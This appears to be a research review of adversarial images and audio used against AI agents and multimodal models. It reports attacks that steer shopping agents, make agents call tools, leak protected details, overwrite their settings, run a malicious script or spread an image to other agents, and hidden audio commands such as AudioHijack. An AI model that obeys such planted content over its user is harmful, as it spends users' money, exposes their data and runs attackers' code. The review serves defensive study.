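Once an agent had picked the attacker's item, it usually went through with the choice. In runs of the full task on the public sites with one agent, SeeAct, the agent selected the item with the altered picture in 90.0% of cases and completed the resulting purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. Most of the runs that ended between these two steps stopped because of loading errors, pop-ups or login pages, and only a few because the agent abandoned the attacker's item.

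The 91.9% figure applies to a well-placed attacker. Han and colleagues had white-box access to the model and could read the agent's code while they built each image, but during the test they could only supply the image. These conditions are realistic for a product built on an open model, which an attacker can download and practise on, but not for an agent whose maker keeps the model secret. All six models in the study were open and well behind the best commercial models of 2026.

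The headline figure also covers pages arranged as they were during the optimisation. When the item moved or its neighbours changed, success on the public sites fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 had a larger effect, lowering average success on the shopping tasks from 93.8% to 73.2%.

Finally, the agents visited the real websites, but the researchers swapped the picture inside their own browser instead of uploading anything. This kept the public safe, but it also meant the image didn't go through whatever processing each site applies to uploads.

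The comparison with earlier methods also needs some caution, because Han and colleagues had to adapt those methods to a task they were not designed for. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, got a similar result when they tried the strongest of the three on other models. Agents chose the attacker's product 31.1% of the time, not far above the 20.7% for unaltered pictures. Both teams were promoting their own methods, so neither comparison is impartial.

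In a study first published in April 2026, Seip and Hein built a mock clothes shop that shows five garments at a time and asked agents running four recent open models to choose one. With a perturbation budget of only 8/255, and again with white-box access, they raised the attacker's share of choices from 20.7% to 83.7%. The attacker's garment could appear in any of the five positions, beside competitors that had not been used in the optimisation. The effect was weaker on a mock accommodation site with eight listings, where the share rose from 11.2% to 50.5%. The models differed widely there, with Qwen3-VL choosing the attacker's listing 89.4% of the time and GLM-4.6V only 25.5%.

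The perturbation in this attack makes the model give one picture much more weight than its neighbours. The attack doesn't fit well into either of the usual categories, misperception and prompt injection, because the model still sees the same garment and the picture contains no instructions. It is also hard to catch by monitoring for forbidden behaviour, because the user asked the agent to buy a shirt. The damage in any one case is small, since the user still gets a shirt, though a worse or more expensive one.

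For comparison, Seip and Hein tested a picture with a plain request to choose the product written across it. This raised the share to only 35.5%. On these open models, a change that people would hardly notice was far more effective than the written request.

### Readable instructions and commercial models

On commercial models the order is reversed. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Berkeley and Meta, put a line of readable text on pictures of documents. Plain text like this is not adversarial media. Apart from Seip and Hein's written request, all the other attacks described so far in this section rely on optimised perturbations. The study's results still matter because they are the best evidence of what a picture can make a commercial agent do.

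In their main test, the user asked an ordinary question about the document, and the added text was meant to make the model call a tool, a function that acts on the outside world, for example by paying a bill or deleting a code repository. An attack succeeded only if the model called the right tool with exactly the attacker's details. This happened in 47% of cases with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and in 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks meant to make the models reveal private details that the developer had told them to protect succeeded more often, in 90% to 99% of cases. Perturbations that the same team made on other models or with earlier methods rarely or never produced the tool calls.

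Those rates depend on a lot of repeated testing beforehand. A second AI model reworded the text up to 1,600 times for each picture, checking the target's response each time. An attacker with a subscription could do this in private, but would need to know roughly the setting in which the victim's agent will encounter the picture.

Chen and colleagues also simulated OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, connected to a channel on the chat service Discord, where any stranger in the channel could send it a message and a picture. The attacker wanted the agent to overwrite a settings file that it reads every time it starts, adding a sentence that permits something it would otherwise refuse. A text message alone never worked with GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A message with a picture worked in 90% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

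The team then sent one such picture and message to a real OpenClaw agent on Discord, which ended up downloading and running a malicious script. One run shows only that this can happen, and the written message contributed to the result. The attack could cause lasting harm because it alters the agent's settings. Even if the attacker or the platform deleted the picture and the message straight afterwards, the agent would keep loading the altered settings until somebody noticed.

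### Images that spread from one agent to another

If an agent can post or send pictures, an altered image might make it pass on copies of that image. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation to support the best-known claim of this kind, that a single image could take over a million agents.

In the simulation, each agent has an album of recent pictures and a short record of its chats. In every round, the program pairs the agents at random, and one agent in each pair asks the other a question. The asker picks a picture from its album to send with the question, and its partner adds the picture to its own album. Gu and colleagues optimised an image so that the asker would pick it whatever the topic, and both agents would write a harmful text that the attacker had chosen.

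Whether such an image spreads depends on two numbers, as with an infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when asking a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, because newer pictures push it out of the album. Only half of the agents ask questions in any round, and a copy adds a new carrier only if the partner did not have one. The share of carriers therefore changes in each round by about

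βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, so the share of agents carrying the image grows only if β is more than twice γ. It then levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. With invented values of β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, 75% of the agents end up carrying the image. With the same β and a γ of 0.4 or more, the image would die out. Early growth is exponential, so the size of the population has little effect on how long the image takes to spread. If carriers always passed the image on and never lost it, reaching a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

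The simulated agents behaved much as the formula predicts. In a group of 256, with the image in one album at the start and a budget of 8/255, about 89% had produced the attacker's text by round 16 and over 99% by round 24. With smaller budgets the spread sometimes stalled, because agents received the image but did not write the text. In the run with a million agents, nearly all had produced it before round 32. Gu and colleagues started that run with the same image in 1,024 albums to save computation, so they did not observe it spread from one agent to a million. The formula and the smaller runs make that a reasonable inference within the simulation.

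The assumptions favor the attacker much more than current real-world conditions do. All one million agents ran the same open model, LLaVA-1.5, and the researchers had white-box access to it. In a smaller test, half of the agents ran a second model, but the researchers had designed the image to work on that model too. Every agent kept an album of pictures, was paired with a random stranger in each round, and had to send a picture with every question it asked. No person or program intervened. If an agent never forwards pictures to strangers, its β is zero, however susceptible its model is.

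Aichberger and colleagues describe a route that needs no such arrangement, in which an altered post could make an agent like or share it and so put it in front of other people's agents. They call this the first demonstration of a computer worm for agents of this kind, but neither of the two outcomes they tested involved sharing anything, and they leave a systematic study to later work. Neither study measured β outside a simulation, that is, how often an agent that comes across such a post would repost it where another susceptible agent will see it.

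## Does one image work on many models?

An image on a public page can reach assistants that run on many different models, and its maker usually has no access to the internals of the commercial ones. If the attack transfers, meaning it works on models that weren't used to make it, the image can threaten most of these assistants rather than just one. So far, transfer has depended on the attacker's aim. Images meant to dictate what a model writes have mostly failed to transfer, but images meant to make a model perceive a different scene now work on most of the commercial models researchers have tried. The published success rates for this second kind depend heavily on what counts as success.

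### Images that take control rarely transfer

The largest search for images that could control many models failed. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Their images were jailbreaks, which users use against their own assistants, but the result also matters for prompt injection, because both attacks need a single image that determines the model's answer whatever the request.

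The team optimised each image with white-box access to one model until that model complied with a wide range of harmful requests, then tested it on the other models. Every image worked only on the model it was optimised for, even when another model shared the same image encoder or language model. The team then optimised images against eight models at once. Each of these images worked on all eight, even for requests not used in the optimisation, but failed on every model outside the group.

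To test how similar two models must be for an image to work on both, Schaeffer and colleagues made close variants of one model and had Claude 3 Opus score the answers for harmfulness. With an image that produced a score of about 87.5% on the original, variants given extra training data scored 40% to 60%, against about 15% without an attack. The image had no effect on a variant that had the same components but was trained in two stages instead of one. Images transferred strongly only when the team could develop them on a set of models that were nearly identical to the target. Outsiders have no such set for a closed commercial model, but they may have one for a product built on a popular open model.

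Bailey, Aichberger, Chen and their colleagues also had little or no success with control images on models left out of the optimisation. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that they largely failed to get such transfer despite serious effort, not that it is impossible. Their methods date from 2024, and methods for misperception attacks have improved a great deal since.

### Images that change what a model perceives often transfer

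*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target scenes, such as a butterfly with a person asleep among cats. The team altered each photograph, within a perturbation budget of 16/255, until openly available image encoders represented it much like its target scene. They queried the commercial models only after finishing the images, prompting each model to describe the altered photographs and checking whether the descriptions fitted the targets.

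In this September study it did so in 77.1% of cases, averaged over ten leading models. Rates ranged from 62.3% for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% for Grok. The average was 81.7% on 14 other widely used models, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 was the most resistant of these at 49.2%. Some of the ten leading models were lighter versions, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a fast edition of Grok, so their average doesn't describe each company's best model.

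In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues tested five newer models in August 2026, again at 16/255. The attack's average success rate was 66.7%, with 55.7% to 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The same attack had averaged 75.0% on six slightly older models. Jia and colleagues had used those six to choose the attack's settings, which slightly inflates that average, so the newer models are the fairer test.

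Attacks have reached these rates only recently. When Nie and colleagues ran other teams' methods on their ten models, two methods presented at a conference in mid-2025 averaged 0.6% and 2.1%. Two from the end of that year averaged 36.2% and 44.0%, and two from early 2026 reached about 65%. Commercial models would have seemed practically immune to anyone who judged the threat by the methods of early 2025.

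Models that reason at length before answering resist these attacks no better. Nie and colleagues found that the attack success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a high level of reasoning. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, compared three commercial models with and without their thinking modes and found differences of less than three percentage points. They suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception before reasoning begins, so the model reasons about the wrong scene.

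### What counts as a success

The teams measured success in nearly the same way. The model under attack describes the altered photograph and, separately, the target scene, and a second AI model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Nie, Yuan and their colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success. Jia and colleagues also counted a score of exactly 0.5, which makes their figures slightly more generous. The percentages don't measure how many users an image would deceive.

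The judge is instructed to give a score of 0.5 to 0.7 when the descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or miss details, 0.7 or higher when the core meaning matches, and 1 when they are nearly identical. An answer can therefore count as a success and still be rather confused. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the original photograph showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. Claude described three sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Other models called some of the altered pictures surreal or glitched while still naming things from the target scene. A user who read either kind of answer would have reason to check the picture.

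Yuan and colleagues show how much the threshold matters. They scored the same answers, from 1,000 altered photographs at 16/255, against four different thresholds:

| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |

The attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 ranges from three in four to one in 26, depending on the threshold. The 0.9 threshold is probably too strict, since two accurate descriptions of the same picture may differ in wording and detail. The 0.7 threshold seems the best measure of how often the model gives a clean description of the attacker's scene. At 0.7, the attack worked on about a quarter of the images with GPT-5.4 and well over half with Claude.

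A cruder check without a similarity score gave similar results. Yuan and colleagues took up to three nouns from the description of each target scene and looked for them in the model's answer. Most of the nouns appeared in 52% of GPT-5.4's answers and 76% of Claude's, close to the rates at the 0.5 threshold. All of them appeared in 20% of GPT-5.4's answers and 28% of Claude's.

The scoring probably went wrong on at least one model. In Yuan and colleagues' test, four older attacks succeeded 9% to 16% of the time on Google's open model Gemma 3, and 54% to 68% of the time at the 0.3 threshold, but no more than 2% of the time on every other model. Attacks that failed on every other model are unlikely to have worked on Gemma, so its descriptions, or the way the judge scored them, probably produced matches regardless of the attack. Scoring unaltered photographs the same way would settle this, and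 every study of this kind would be easier to interpret if it reported that figure beside the attack's.

The procedure also provides little evidence about the swaps most likely to hurt someone, because it tests swaps between unrelated things, such as a butterfly and a bedroom. The ETH Zurich images, by contrast, made models mistake one medicine for another and a poisonous mushroom for an edible one. A judge told to ignore fine detail might rate descriptions of two mushrooms as similar even without an attack. Swapping similar things could be easier, because the image needs less change, or harder, because the model has to get a particular detail wrong.

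Two further tests by Nie and colleagues rely less on a judge's opinion. In the first, they asked six models questions about the original photographs. The models' accuracy, with partial credit, fell from 60.7% to 16.1% when the photographs were altered. This shows that the models lost the original content, but not that they gave an answer the attacker wanted. In the second, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to decide whether pictures contained violence, sexual content or other unsafe material, a yes-or-no decision that a real moderation system might act on. After the alteration, the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 recognised fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

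Success rates depend on the budget as much as on the threshold. A budget of 16/255 is twice what the Zurich team used for most of its pictures. When Nie and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255, average success on six of their models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%, and on Kimi K2.5 from 79.7% to 25%. With the same change, the success rate of Yuan and colleagues' attack on three commercial models fell from 60.0% to 28.3%, and at 4/255 it fell to 4.0%. An attacker who wants an image to look unaltered on close inspection must therefore accept a much lower success rate.

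### The same file on several companies' models

An average over ten models doesn't show whether the same files work on all of them, but the published rates for individual models narrow the range. In Nie and colleagues' main test, 22.8% of the files failed on GPT-5.4, 18.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even if no file failed on more than one of these models, the failures would cover only 60.3% of the files, so at least 39.7% must have worked on all three. At most 77.2% can have done so, because only that share worked on GPT-5.4.

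The calculation assumes that every model received the same 1,000 files. The design implies this, since the team finished the files before trying them on any commercial model. If Jia and colleagues also tested every model on the same files, between 18.2% and 61.4% of those files worked on all three of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. At Yuan and colleagues' stricter threshold of 0.7, the share that worked on all three models in the table could be anything from zero to 26.8%.

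A single file can mislead the products of several competing companies, and such files are common when the perturbation limit is 16/255. An attacker also doesn't need a high average success rate, because they can test files in private and post only the ones that work.

### Why the attacker's aim makes such a difference

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation for the failure of control images. They argue that different models receive the same data, but each converts it into its own internal numbers. An attack on the shared data can therefore transfer between models, while an attack on one model's internal numbers usually can't.

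Suppose a network turns a picture into two internal numbers and bases its answer on the first. A second network computes the same two numbers but stores them in the opposite order, and bases its answer on the second. The two networks give identical answers to every picture, so any change to a picture that fools one also fools the other. But if an attacker instead adds 1 directly to the first internal number in each network, the first network's answer changes and the second's does not, because the second network does not use its first number.

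Gupta and colleagues prove the general version. Let φ(x) be the list of H internal numbers that a network computes from an input x, and let w be the weights that turn this list into the output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network computes the same function, but with its internal numbers rotated at random. The attacker finds the most damaging small change to the first network's internal numbers and applies the same change to the second. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, has an average size of about

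√(2 / (πH)).

For a network with 4,096 internal numbers, that is 1.2%. The change is also as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. The chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over is below three in a billion.

Real networks are not random rotations of each other, so the team also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to input pictures designed to fool one classifier fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal numbers hardly transferred, apart from occasional successes in the first layer, where the networks had little chance to diverge. Attacks that changed a language model's internal numbers also failed on other models. Attacks in ordinary text did transfer between models that accept both text and images, although a single text could work every time on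 one model and never on another.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture affects the language model inside an assistant more like a change to its internal numbers than like data in a format shared between models. Text arrives as words from a vocabulary, but a picture arrives as a list of numbers that a connecting layer has translated into that model's internal format. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' results well. Two models with the same image encoder can still have different connecting layers, and transfer was partial between nearly identical models whose formats partly matched. Gupta and colleagues also found that control images could transfer between two models whose formats were closely aligned.

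Taken literally, though, the explanation would also mean that the misperception images of 2026 can't transfer, and they do. The difference is probably in how the two attacks work. To dictate a sentence, an image has to send the language model a signal in its private format. To make the model mistake a butterfly for a bedroom, an image only has to make the encoder classify it as a bedroom, and the rest of the model then works normally. Developers train encoders on similar pictures and captions, so encoders from different companies should mostly recognize the same things in a picture, and may share some of the same mistakes. In that respect, misperception attacks resemble the older attacks on classifiers, which also transferred.

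Nie and colleagues offer some support for this. They compared how open encoders and two open assistants organise the same 1,000 captioned pictures and found similar arrangements, but they warn that this similarity doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer. A better test would take one set of models and build two images for each photograph, one to change the perceived scene and one to dictate a sentence. Gupta and colleagues say that the brain-implant comparison fits best where developers attach a separate encoder to a finished language model. It may suit some newer models less well, because they learn from pictures and text together from the start.

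The distinction protects agents less than it may seem to. An attacker who can't make an unfamiliar agent write a command may still be able to lead it to a wrong conclusion by changing what it perceives. The candy watch that ChatGPT Atlas recommended, for example, contained no instruction. A misperception is enough to get a worse product bought, though running a chosen program on a stranger's computer requires control of the model's output.

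### Do files outlast model updates?

A new attack that works on a new model is bad news about attackers who are still active, because they can keep posting fresh files. Whether the hazard lasts depends on old files, which nobody improves after posting them. The most direct test would be to store a set of files and try them again after each update. The 2026 studies of commercial models do not report such a test. They do compare older and newer versions from the same company:

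| Company | Older model | Newer model | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 92.5% | GPT-5.4: 60.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Google | Gemini 2.5: 81.3% | Gemini 3.1: 70.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.6: 69.2% | Claude 4.7: 76.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6, three versions: 55.7–61.4% | Jia and colleagues |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% | Jia and colleagues |
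| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% | Jia and colleagues |

The first three rows come from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that an update does not necessarily make a model more robust. The table supports this, since attack success fell in four of the six comparisons and rose in two. One possible reason is that some new versions keep the old image encoder while others replace it, but the companies don't disclose which.

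The comparison is also evidence of how old files would fare on newer models, because these attacks are made without querying the model they target. A file made while GPT-4o was current would be no different from one made later by the same method, so testing one file on an old and a new model in the same week is a fair substitute for waiting for the next model. Of Wang and colleagues' 1,000 files, 925 worked on GPT-4o and 608 on GPT-5.4. If both models received the same files, at least 533 of the 608 also worked on GPT-4o, because only 75 had failed on it. So between 58% and 66% of the files that fooled GPT-4o also fooled GPT-5.4. The same calculation gives at least 63% from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 and at least 66% from Claude 4.6 to 4.7.

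This overstates how well real old files would last. Wang and colleagues developed their method in 2026, with GPT-5.4 among its test models, and nobody had it when GPT-4o was new. M-Attack is a better stand-in for old files because another team published it in 2025, before GPT-5.4 existed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on GPT-4o in 68.1% of cases and on GPT-5.4 in 23.0%, so at most about a third of the files that worked on the older model can have worked on the newer one. Other tests of M-Attack on GPT-5.4, by Nie, Yuan and Jia and their colleagues, gave similar success rates of between 21.9% and 29.1%. On Claude, however, M-Attack's success rate rose from 44.2% to 52.7% after the update.

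Jia and colleagues' August test also covers attack methods older than the models they were used on. They ran a February 2026 successor to M-Attack on both older and newer models. It succeeded 45.4% of the time on GPT-5.5 and between 24.5% and 32.3% of the time on the three versions of GPT-5.6. Its success rate fell from 72.3% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.9% on Opus 5, but rose from 52.5% on the older Gemini model to 55.3% on the newer one. They used the same 1,000 pairs of photographs and targets for the older and newer models, but do not state whether they reused the finished adversarial images.

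This evidence suggests that posted misperception images would work on fewer models after each round of updates, though some would still work after several rounds. The decline would be faster for some companies' models than for others. These figures come from files sent directly to the models, so they don't account for any damage that copying and reposting might do to the images.

Control images appear to lose their effect much faster, at least on the small open model that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They built an image for a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried it on later versions of the model as training continued. By the third pass through the same data, the score had fallen from about 87.5% to about 40%, close to the 30% that the model scored without any attack. Ordinary further training caused the drop, without any attempt to defend the model. This helps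 only if someone continues the training, which the owner of a downloaded model may never do.

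## Are sound and video a similar hazard?

A single recording has already set off voice assistants in many homes at once. On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a television advertisement in which an actor spoke the phrase that wakes Google's devices and asked what a Whopper was. Viewers' Google Home smart speakers read out the opening of Wikipedia's article on the burger. Members of the public soon edited the article, according to the BBC's *Burger King advert sabotaged on Wikipedia*. One person called the Whopper the "worst hamburger product", and another listed cyanide as an ingredient.

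IOL's *Burger King ad threatens to renew debate* (2017) reported that the advertisement stopped working about three hours after its release. The speakers lit up but stayed silent, though they still answered owners who asked the question themselves. Google did not publicly confirm that it had blocked the advertisement. Burger King then changed the sound and claimed that the new version, broadcast the same night, got past the block every time (Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017)). But Roberts's *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home* (2017) reported that Google had stopped the late-night broadcasts from working. Burger King's claim is weak evidence because the company wanted publicity.

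Amazon had similar trouble when an earlier broadcast made Echo speakers across America add items to their owners' shopping lists, according to *Alexa Super Bowl Ad*. Amazon now prepares for advertisements it knows about in advance. When any other broadcast wakes many speakers at once, Amazon's servers detect the matching audio the speakers send and stop more of them from responding. Amazon said this keeps 80% to 90% of devices quiet (Fortune (2018)).

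These were audible commands with no perturbation, the spoken equivalent of an instruction printed on a picture. They still show how far one recording can reach, and how quickly a company can act when every device depends on its servers. Amazon's method would work less well against a clip posted online, because people play it at different times, so there is no sudden burst of matching audio to detect.

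### Models that take in sound directly

Voice assistants in 2017 worked in stages. A speech recogniser transcribed what the microphone picked up, and other software acted on the text. To hide a command in a sound, an attacker had to make the recogniser transcribe the sound as that command. Kingsley (2026), in *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, recounts that in 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, transcribe altered audio files as any phrase they chose. They reported that the altered files were over 99.9% similar to the originals.

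Many newer models skip the transcript. The language model receives the sound as an embedding or as codes from a fixed vocabulary, alongside any typed words. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that transcribing speech first is slow and loses information about the sound.

The transcript limited attackers to words, which a developer could scan for suspicious commands. Without it, music or background noise can affect the model's reply even if it contains no speech, and there is no text to inspect. The user's spoken request and the recording they want analysed may also both reach the model as sound, which makes it harder for the model to tell an instruction from material it should only analyse.

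### AudioHijack

In Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack attack, the attacker controls only a recording that reaches someone else's assistant, such as a clip the user wants transcribed or one participant's voice in an online meeting. They don't know what the user will ask.

The team made altered recordings for 13 open models, with white-box access to each, and tested every recording on 100 user requests not used in the optimisation. They tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to be unable to hear, refusing the request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, taking on a new persona and misusing a tool.

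Average success was between 84% and 94% for the five kinds of attack that involve no tools. On the three models that could use tools, it ranged from 79% for emailing the user's calendar to a stranger to 96% for a web search the user hadn't asked for. The test for success in these tool attacks was stricter than many in this field, because an attempt counted only if the tool call ran with the right details.

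Some models resisted better than others. One small model from the French company Mistral AI sent the calendar in only 59% of trials, because it often asked the user for confirmation first. Against SpeechGPT, attacks succeeded only 15% to 42% of the time on misbehaviours that didn't involve tools. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of just 1,000 sound codes, compared with more than 16,300 in two other models of the same type. Having fewer codes gives an attacker less room for fine adjustments.

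A short altered passage is also less effective in a long recording. The team altered 15 seconds of a longer clip to make Gemma-3n, a small Google model, output that it couldn't hear. This worked in 97% of trials with a one-minute clip, but in 58% with a ten-minute one. An attacker might therefore do better with a short voice message than with one passage in an hour-long podcast.

### Would anyone hear the difference?

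Chen and colleagues included no human listeners in their study, so nobody has measured how many people would notice the changes. They still describe the changes as imperceptible, and Futurism's *The Quiet Place* called them "completely undetectable to the human ear".

The team calculated sound quality instead. On average, the recordings had roughly 700 to 1,000 times as much power as the changes to them. Speech clips scored 3.16 on a standard estimate of how listeners would rate them, where the best possible score is about 4.5. These figures suggest the changes are modest. However, the team compared each altered clip with a processed copy of the original rather than the untouched recording, so the scores leave out part of the difference a listener might hear.

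Older attacks were tested on listeners. In CommanderSong, a 2018 project that hid spoken commands in songs, 204 people heard the altered songs and none identified the commands, according to Kingsley. This is a more direct test, but people who didn't identify a command may still have noticed something odd about the song.

### Commercial models and transfer

The researchers also sent altered recordings to three models that Microsoft and Mistral AI offer as commercial services, and they reported the weakness to both companies. This table gives the success rates:

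| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a new persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For the first two models, the team had made the recordings using open versions of the same models. An attacker could realistically do the same, since companies often publish a model and also sell access to it, but the team wasn't attacking an unknown system. The team also sent only recordings that had already worked on the open version, so the percentages overstate how often a newly made recording would succeed.

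Voxtral Small is the more interesting case because the recordings came from a smaller model in the same family, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. Schaeffer and colleagues found no such transfer when they tried control images on models that shared an encoder. The audio result shows that related products can share a weakness, though the sample was again limited to recordings that had worked on the smaller model.

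Adversarial audio seems to transfer poorly between model families. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) attacked three open models in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* and found that perturbations made for one did not work on the other two. Chen and colleagues likewise call transfer between model families insufficient. Commercial speech recognisers are also hard to attack without inside access. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Hearing Without Noticing?* that such attacks need large changes, which often make the audio noisy or garbled.

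There is no audio equivalent yet of the pictures that mislead several companies' leading models at once. Part of the reason may be that AudioHijack is designed to dictate the model's reply, and images made for that purpose rarely transfer between models either. Images that make a model misperceive what they show do transfer. A similar audio attack might make a model mistake one person's voice for another's, or a fire alarm for birdsong, but researchers have tested this on current commercial models much less than they have tested pictures.

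Audible speech added to a recording already misleads a leading commercial model. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models misleading questions about sounds that weren't in a recording, and also inserted synthetic speech describing events that hadn't happened. The attacks succeeded 79.65% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 95.35% of the time on Audio Flamingo 3, an open model. Neither method uses a perturbation, so the results don't show that a hidden change to the sound would work on Gemini.

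### What compression does to altered sound

Sound posted online usually goes through lossy compression, which shrinks files by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Messaging apps and internet calls often use the Opus format, while streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. A perturbation is also meant to be hard to notice, so compression tends to remove some of it. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), a study of sounds that disrupt speech models, found that compression weakened its attack. Filtering the sound or changing its sample rate can have similar effects.

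But compression is an unreliable defence. Roh and colleagues compared two kinds of perturbation designed with compression in mind, a conventional kind and a new kind better suited to surviving it. The table shows how often each made the open model Qwen2-Audio write the attacker's exact words in tests on 50 speech clips compressed to 128 kilobits per second, a common bitrate for music.

| Format | Conventional perturbation | New perturbation |
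|---|---|---|
| Opus | 26% | 88% |
| MP3 | 24% | 88% |
| AAC | 0% | 2% |

The new attack had an average success rate of 85.5% after Opus compression at moderate quality, across three models and several kinds of recording. AAC compression stopped nearly all the speech attacks on two of the models, but on the third, Qwen2.5-Omni, the attack still worked on 66% of similar speech clips at the same quality. AAC protected music less well on that model, where 84% of attacks using songs altered to make it report that it had found no copyright match succeeded after compression.

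Heavier compression weakened the attack further. At 16 kilobits per second, an eighth of the bitrate in the table, Opus cut the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni to 36% for the speech clips and 29% for the copyright task. The attack was also less effective with Mandarin speech. In a simulated job interview, it made the model strongly recommend 84% of English-speaking candidates but only about 21% of Mandarin-speaking candidates, even without compression.

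The new perturbations were probably easier to notice than AudioHijack's. In the comparison with the conventional attack, they had about a quarter of the power of the original sound. Power is only a rough guide to what people hear, and the speech remained easy to understand according to a calculated measure of intelligibility. But a listener could still find such a clip distorted, so these results do not show that a perturbation can be both hard to notice and resistant to compression.

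Roh and colleagues also considered attackers who dealt with the system directly, such as a caller to a bank or a musician uploading a track. They did not test clips that strangers might come across and give to their own assistants. Chen and colleagues did not report AudioHijack's success rates after lossy compression. They applied filtering and similar processing only to see whether it could expose altered files, which it did poorly. They suspect this was because the perturbation survived the processing, but a detector can fail for other reasons.

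### Sound playing in a room

An assistant receives an uploaded file almost unchanged. A sound played in a room first has to pass through a loudspeaker, the air and a microphone, and it matters only if an assistant is listening.

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tested this on Qwen2-Audio with white-box access. They made short noises that caused the model to write a phrase such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". The noises worked every time when the model received them as files. The team then played noises through a laptop's speaker, recorded them on an iPhone and gave the recordings to the model. In this test, noises made without allowing for playback never worked, but the best version that did allow for it worked in all ten attempts.

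Those attempts were ten replies sampled from the model rather than tests in ten different rooms, so they show little about whether the attack would work at other distances or on other devices. The model also only wrote the phrase and had no calendar to change. The researchers acknowledge that they left out ordinary safeguards such as a separate wake-word detector.

The recorded noise was fragile, too. Changing its sample rate by a fifth cut its success rate to zero, although the original file still worked after the same change. Compression with a neural network also stopped the recorded noise every time. But when told to ignore background noise, the model still wrote "Hey Qwen" in every attempt.

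A cruder attack tries to make an assistant mishear its user. When the team mixed a noise into 2,000 speech files, the model's transcripts had about 55 errors for every 100 words, compared with 21 for random noise of similar strength. Playing the noise alongside speech in a room also garbled the transcripts. Such noise could make a voice assistant useless near the loudspeaker, but it wouldn't let an attacker choose what the assistant does.

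The test closest to someone playing a posted clip aloud is much older. Kingsley recounts that the CommanderSong team uploaded a song with a hidden command to YouTube and played it through a loudspeaker. A speech recogniser still picked out "open the door" from up to half a metre away. In a test without YouTube, with the loudspeaker 1.5 metres from a phone, hidden commands worked up to 96% of the time on Kaldi, an open speech recogniser. So a hidden command can survive both a platform's processing and a short distance through the air. Nobody appears to have repeated the full test on a current commercial assistant.

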